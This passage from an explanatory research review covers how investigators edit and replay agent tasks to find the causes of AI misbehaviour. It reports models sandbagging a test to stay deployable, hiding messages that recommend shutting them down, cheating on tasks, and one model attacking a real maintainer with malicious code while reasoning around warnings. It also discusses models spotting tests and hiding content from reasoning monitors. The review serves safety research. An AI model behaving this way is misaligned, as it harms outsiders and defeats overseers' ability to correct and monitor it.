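Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, looked for effects that hold more widely. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, some adapted from *Agentic Misalignment*, and recorded how often the models did something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing them. They varied 12 factors randomly and independently across more than 600,000 runs. They also used random combinations of factors when adjusting the workplaces, so that the scenarios did not depend on any particular threat.

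Their model of the probability $p$ of such an action is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+c_1(F_1)+\dots+c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $b$ sets the starting rate for a given model and workplace, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of factor $i$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. A goal conflict multiplied the odds by roughly 1.5, depending on the models' capability. That would raise a 10% rate to about 14% and a 50% rate to 60%.

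When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model, it made bad behaviour more common in 92% of cases. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. These results agree in direction with the 2025 study and make it unlikely that the effect of goal conflict came from one unusual scenario. But plain instructions, such as telling the model not to do anything people would disapprove of, mattered about as much.

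The scenarios also varied in whether the bad action could achieve anything. A model that hides a message to save itself has no reason to do so if hiding it would not help. This had only a small effect, which is some evidence that the models were not carefully weighing consequences. However, this information was subtler than the threats and conflicts in the scenarios, so the models may have missed it.

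Knowing that a factor affects an agent's behaviour does not reveal the agent's motive. In one workplace task, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often did not send it, which counted as bad behaviour. But many of them had first asked the user for clarification, which is arguably what a careful assistant should do when people disagree. UK AISI concludes that the earlier cases of harmful behaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment in those situations, but says it does not know why goal conflicts have this effect.

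The researchers had adjusted all 11 workplaces until models misbehaved. The results therefore support claims about which factors make misbehaviour more likely, but they cannot show how often it happens in ordinary use.

### Edits after real incidents

Investigators have also begun to edit transcripts of incidents that happened outside simulations. In a 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet during an exercise. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. If that belief explained its actions, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm.

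This result is evidence against the claim that the model made an honest mistake. It does not fully rule out a mistake, because a model that acknowledges a greater chance of real harm may still think a simulation is more likely. The result is also not evidence of a broader harmful aim, since Anthropic reports that its models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they were given.

After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the evaluation organisation METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something even worse under different circumstances. Investigators can't learn this from a record of what the agent did, so they would have to change the circumstances and run the model again. METR expects that a full investigation, which would also trace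 the behaviour back to the model's training, could take weeks or months.

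## Why an edit to an agent's task may not isolate a cause

Editing an agent's task changes its text, but the investigator's hypothesis is usually about what the agent believes or wants. The edit tests that hypothesis only if the agent notices the new text, understands it as intended and draws no other conclusions from it. This is rarely a problem with a lender's model, which takes in an income of £45,000 as a number, but an agent has to interpret what it reads.

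| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Belief changes as intended | Evidence for the hypothesis, if nothing else changed | Evidence against the hypothesis |
| Belief stays the same | Something else about the edit had an effect | The edit did not test the hypothesis |

Nobody can observe these beliefs directly. Investigators have to infer them from the agent's reasoning, its answers to questions or its other actions.

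### Edits that misfired

Singh and colleagues ran into this problem with the arithmetic test in which DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs. They suspected that R1 had misread what the user wanted. To test this, they told it in an added sentence that the goal was to get an accurate picture of its maximum mathematical capabilities. R1 still scored low in 50 of 143 runs (34.9%).

This result probably understates the role of confusion. Taken at face value, it suggests that confusion explained less than half of the low scores, and that R1 might have been protecting itself in the rest. But in many runs R1 acknowledged the new sentence and still gave priority to the documentation, which said that a high score would prevent its deployment. In one, it wrote that "we must avoid being too good at arithmetic to be deployed" and planned to get five answers right and five wrong. The more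 thorough edits described earlier reduced the rate to about 4%.

Investigators risk circular reasoning if they treat every edit that leaves the behaviour in place as a failed edit, because no result could then refute the confusion hypothesis. They need evidence, independent of the behaviour, that an edit failed. R1's reasoning provides some, but it is ambiguous, since a model with the goal of being deployed might have written the same sentence.

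Another edit changed more than the researchers intended. Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in 76.8% of runs of the number-guessing task, and they wanted to know whether presenting it as a serious assessment contributed to this. When they presented it as a casual game, cheating fell to 56.5%. However, the model's reasoning also treated the task more often as a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking puzzle in which players are supposed to find a hidden way in. In such a puzzle, opening the file with the secret number looks like the intended solution.

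The edit may therefore have had two opposite effects that partly cancelled out, leaving the 20-point drop. If reading the task as a puzzle added 10 points, for example, removing the serious setting must have cut cheating by 30. Nobody has measured the real figure. Runs already heading towards cheating might also produce talk of puzzles, rather than such talk leading to cheating. An investigator could check by stating in both versions that the task has no hidden trick, then seeing whether the gap between them grows.

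Edits can also remove a cause by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review. They traced this behavior to a line in its instructions about being "direct, honest, and bold". In another case, a model invented a file name because it was told to include "NO other text" in its response. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. An investigator who rewrote all the instructions to test some other motive could delete such a line and attribute the new behavior to the wrong change.

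### Causes that hide one another

An edit can work as intended and still give a misleading result, because another cause sustains the behaviour. In the funding-email task, Kimi K2.5 might have been more alarmed by the surveillance because the company was based in Myanmar, a country it associates with human rights abuses. But when Singh and colleagues moved the company to Sweden, disclosure fell only from 65% to 59%, not a significant difference. Many investigators would have stopped considering the country at this point.

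The researchers tried the move again after removing the ethical and legal concerns, both with and without a sentence noting that the company's investor materials referred to "regional security services" without naming the client. This sentence gave Kimi a separate reason to correct the record.

| | Myanmar | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence about investor materials kept | 18% | 13% |
| Sentence removed | 19% | 3% |

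Removing only the sentence did not reduce disclosure, and moving only the company reduced it by 5 points. Doing both reduced it by 15 points. Each factor masked the other's effect, so someone who tested them one at a time might have dismissed both.

Statisticians speak of an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. Here its size is the difference between the two effects of moving the company:

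$$(19-3)-(18-13)=11\ \text{points}$$

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because the estimate combines the errors of four rates. Kimi made 70 disclosures to investors, at a rate of 65%, which implies about 108 runs of the original task. If each version in the table had as many runs, the margin of error on the 11-point interaction would be about 13 points. The drop from 19% to 3% is unlikely to be luck, but the size of the interaction is uncertain.

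Moving the company to Sweden reduced the odds of disclosure by a factor of about 1.5 when the sentence was present and about 7.6 when it was absent. The statistical model in *Propensity Inference* gives each factor a fixed effect on the odds, so it would not capture an interaction like this unless someone added a term for it.

The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly with the number of factors. With six factors, each either present or absent, removing one at a time takes 7 versions of the task, counting the original. Also removing each pair brings the total to 22, and testing every combination takes $2^6=64$. At 100 runs per version, that is 700, 2,200 or 6,400 runs.

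The investigator can use fewer versions by removing each factor separately from the full task, then adding each one separately to a version that contains none of them. This takes 14 versions for six factors. Adding factors would have exposed the masking in Kimi's case. Starting from the version with 3% disclosure, moving the company back to Myanmar raises the rate to 19%, and restoring the sentence instead raises it to 13%.

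Removing factors from the full task is still necessary, because some, such as the sentence about automation, have an effect only when others are present.

These shortcuts work less well when the factors interact in complicated ways. In the tampering test, Singh and colleagues varied who wrote the note and the reason for tampering, in combination. The reason affected whose tampering DeepSeek V3.2 was more willing to conceal. They say they would have low confidence in predicting its behaviour for a combination they had not run.

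### Why long tasks are harder

An agent chooses each step partly based on what it has already read and done. An edit near the start of a task can therefore change every later step. Comparing the final outcomes with and without the edit measures its total effect, which combines all of these changes.

Suppose an agent that writes funding emails opens the client's contract in 80% of runs. It discloses a problem in 60% of the runs where it opens the contract and 10% of the runs where it doesn't, or 50% overall. An investigator then makes the legal review sound less alarming, and the agent opens the contract in only 30% of runs. Even if the agent is just as willing to disclose what it finds, so that the 60% and 10% rates stay the same, overall disclosure falls to 25%.

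The investigator would be right that the edit halved disclosure, but might wrongly conclude that the agent had become less honest when it had only become less thorough. A company that wanted more disclosure would have to get the agent to read the contract, and training it to be more honest might achieve very little.

Small differences at the start of a run can have large effects. Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs of the number-guessing task. Singh and colleagues kept only the opening of the reasoning from one of those six runs and let the model continue from there. The model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. The opening, which did not mention cheating, restated the rules, including a ban on writing Python code, and noted that the model would need a good strategy.

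The researchers found a similar pattern in K2 Thinking, which cheated more often when its first ten paragraphs focused on the rules, the grading and what the test expected. An edit could therefore change how often an agent cheats by making it think about the rules first, even if the edit was unrelated to the motive under investigation.

### Replaying a run from a chosen point

Investigators can separate some of these effects by replaying a run:

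1. Save everything the agent has seen and done up to a chosen step.
2. Restore that state in two copies and change one thing in one of them.
3. Let the agent continue many times from each copy.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

If the change is to the agent's own action at step $t$, the comparison estimates

$$\Delta_t=E[Y\mid s_t,a]-E[Y\mid s_t,a']$$

where $s_t$ is the restored state, $a$ is the original action, $a'$ is the alternative, and $Y$ is 1 if the behaviour occurs by the end of the run and 0 if it does not. $E$ stands for the average over continuations. In the contract example, replaying from just after the agent opened the contract would give a disclosure rate of 60% with either legal review. The investigator could then infer that the edit worked by changing what the agent read.

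Researchers have developed replay mainly for training agents. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) applies it to agents that write software. It restores a selected step, has the agent take a different action, runs a new continuation and subtracts the new outcome from the original one. The outcomes in a single pair may differ only by chance. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replay from a restored state identifies the average difference between two choices, and analyses sampling error and what happens when the replay conditions get worse.

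An average over continuations does not show what would have happened in one particular run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) addresses this by keeping the randomness the same. The model chooses each word by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. The method saves those random numbers and reuses them with a different prompt. Chance events in the agent's environment are not recorded, so the method estimates them from what happened in the original run and reuses the estimates in a simulation.

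Using the same random numbers in both runs requires more access to the model than an outside auditor usually has. It also becomes less meaningful as the runs diverge, because the same number then applies to a word choice in a different sentence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) works with the meaning of actions instead of individual words, using categories defined by experts or another language model. Its method needs no access to the model's internals. On three benchmarks, including a game about social decisions, its counterfactual actions were more consistent in meaning with the original actions than those from word-level methods.

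UK AISI has used replay to investigate a real incident. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. In its reasoning, it stated that these people were part of the simulation. Like Anthropic in the similar incident described above, UK AISI tested whether correcting this mistake would stop the model.

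Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, produced such a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They either let Mythos 5 continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

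With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is evidence that the attack did not depend on an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's statements as "motivated reasoning" because its invalid arguments always favoured continuing. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also use such assistants.

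The interpretation depends on whether the model's answers reflect what it assumed while working. Mythos 5 sometimes still called the maintainer simulated during the task, even after the summary had indicated otherwise, so the edits may have changed its answers more than its working assumptions. The results also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

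Replay also creates histories that might never occur. In the edited summary, the agent had learned that the maintainer was real but kept preparing an attack anyway. The researchers made their 16 edits compatible with each other, but in one of the three runs where Mythos 5 ignored the warning, its reasoning discussed contradictions in the summary. Replaying from an earlier point would avoid some of these contradictions, but more of the later steps could then change.

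### Agents that suspect a test

An odd loan application may show only how a model treats odd applications. An odd task may also lead the agent to conclude that it is being tested and change its behaviour for that reason. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes the effect of an edit harder to interpret, because one edit can change both the factor of interest and the agent's suspicion. Adding the heading "DO NOT ATTACK", for example, could stop an attack partly by making the task look like a test of obedience.

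In the funding-email task, Kimi mentioned the possibility of a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Singh and colleagues conclude that it noticed the artificial setting without working out what they were measuring. They call this simulation awareness. But in one run Kimi wrote that this looked like "a test scenario about ethical decision-making in AI", so it came close to guessing the purpose at least once. The comparison may also rest on very few runs. If only 10 runs mentioned a test, a rate of 65% among them would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

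Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* found that, in its blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and about 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test.

Neither comparison tests the effect of suspicion directly, because the researchers grouped the runs by what the model happened to write. Claude may have been more cautious for some other reason in the runs where it mentioned a test. Kimi's suspicion may have had an effect that other differences between the runs cancelled out.

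UK AISI's incident report shows how much this can matter when comparing models. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% and 0% for two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. But the later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

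Counting unprompted remarks may understate a model's awareness. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. The question itself may have prompted that answer. Even so, the low rate at which Kimi mentioned a test does not show that it rarely suspected one.

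A model that thinks it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in an attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of the hacking runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The researchers left Astra out of their replay experiments because its awareness of the simulation was too high for them to trust the results. It may therefore already be hard to interpret how some of the strongest models respond to edits to simulated tasks.

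Singh and colleagues excluded the runs in which Kimi mentioned a test, which can create an effect where none exists. Suppose an agent attacks in 50 of 100 runs, with or without an edit, but the edit makes it mention a test in 20 of the 50 runs without an attack. After excluding those 20, an investigator would find 50 attacks in 80 runs (62.5%) and conclude that the edit had made attacks more common. With fewer than 10% of runs excluded, a true rate of 65% could shift by about 7 points at most. That is small compared with the 30-point effect of the ethical edit, but larger than the 6-point effect of moving the company to Sweden. Reporting the results with and without the excluded runs would show whether the exclusion changes the findings.

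### Checking what an edit changed

Singh and colleagues recommend testing a hypothesis with several edits that have little in common. If different edits all move the behaviour in the predicted direction, a single accidental side effect is less likely to explain the result. But the edits have to differ in their side effects as well as their wording. Both successful edits to R1's arithmetic test made the threat less prominent, so they had the same possible flaw. Järviniemi and colleagues tested random selections of their 16 edits, which at least keeps the result from depending on one sentence.

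Their other main recommendation is to read the agent's reasoning before and after an edit. This is how they discovered that R1 had argued its way around the added sentence and that the casual game had suggested a puzzle. The agent's explanations of its actions can serve a similar purpose. When the researchers replaced the surveillance of people with the tracking of vehicles, Kimi's explanations stopped mentioning human rights, and the share that mentioned any ethical concern fell from 84% to 26%. The edit removed most of the ethical concern but not all of it, so the 30-point drop in disclosure may understate how much ethics mattered.

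Reading the runs can also help explain why a general statement of lawfulness had such a large effect when the company was helping a government displace people. Legality contributed to Kimi's decision not to disclose in 43% of those runs, compared with about 20% in most other cases. The researchers do not know why legality mattered so much more there.

This check depends on the agent writing down how it understood the edit, which is becoming less certain. UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

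*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard for them to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

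OpenAI has become less optimistic about the same problem. In March 2026, its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

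A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down could also reinterpret an added sentence that way. R1's reinterpretation was easy to spot because R1 explained it. If it hadn't, the investigators would have seen only that the low scores continued, and might have blamed self-preservation. Written reasoning was often missing in UK AISI's experiments, where only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

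Even when an agent's reasoning is unreadable, comparing behaviour rates can show that an edit to its task had an effect, but it is harder to tell how the agent interpreted the edit. For open models, Singh and colleagues suggest measuring how an edit changes the probability the model gives to each word of its reasoning, which could reveal where the edit altered its processing. They have not tested this method, and it would miss anything the model does not write down.

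An investigator can also infer whether the agent understood the edit from a different action, as the researchers did when they checked that R1 would report tampering done for fun. Other tasks could include a second, harmless decision that should change only if the agent has understood the edit.

Singh and colleagues also propose prediction as a measure of how well they understand a behaviour. An investigator would use the results of some edits to predict the behaviour rate for untested combinations, and then run them. If an edit changed something other than its intended target, or if one factor was masking another, some of these predictions should fail.
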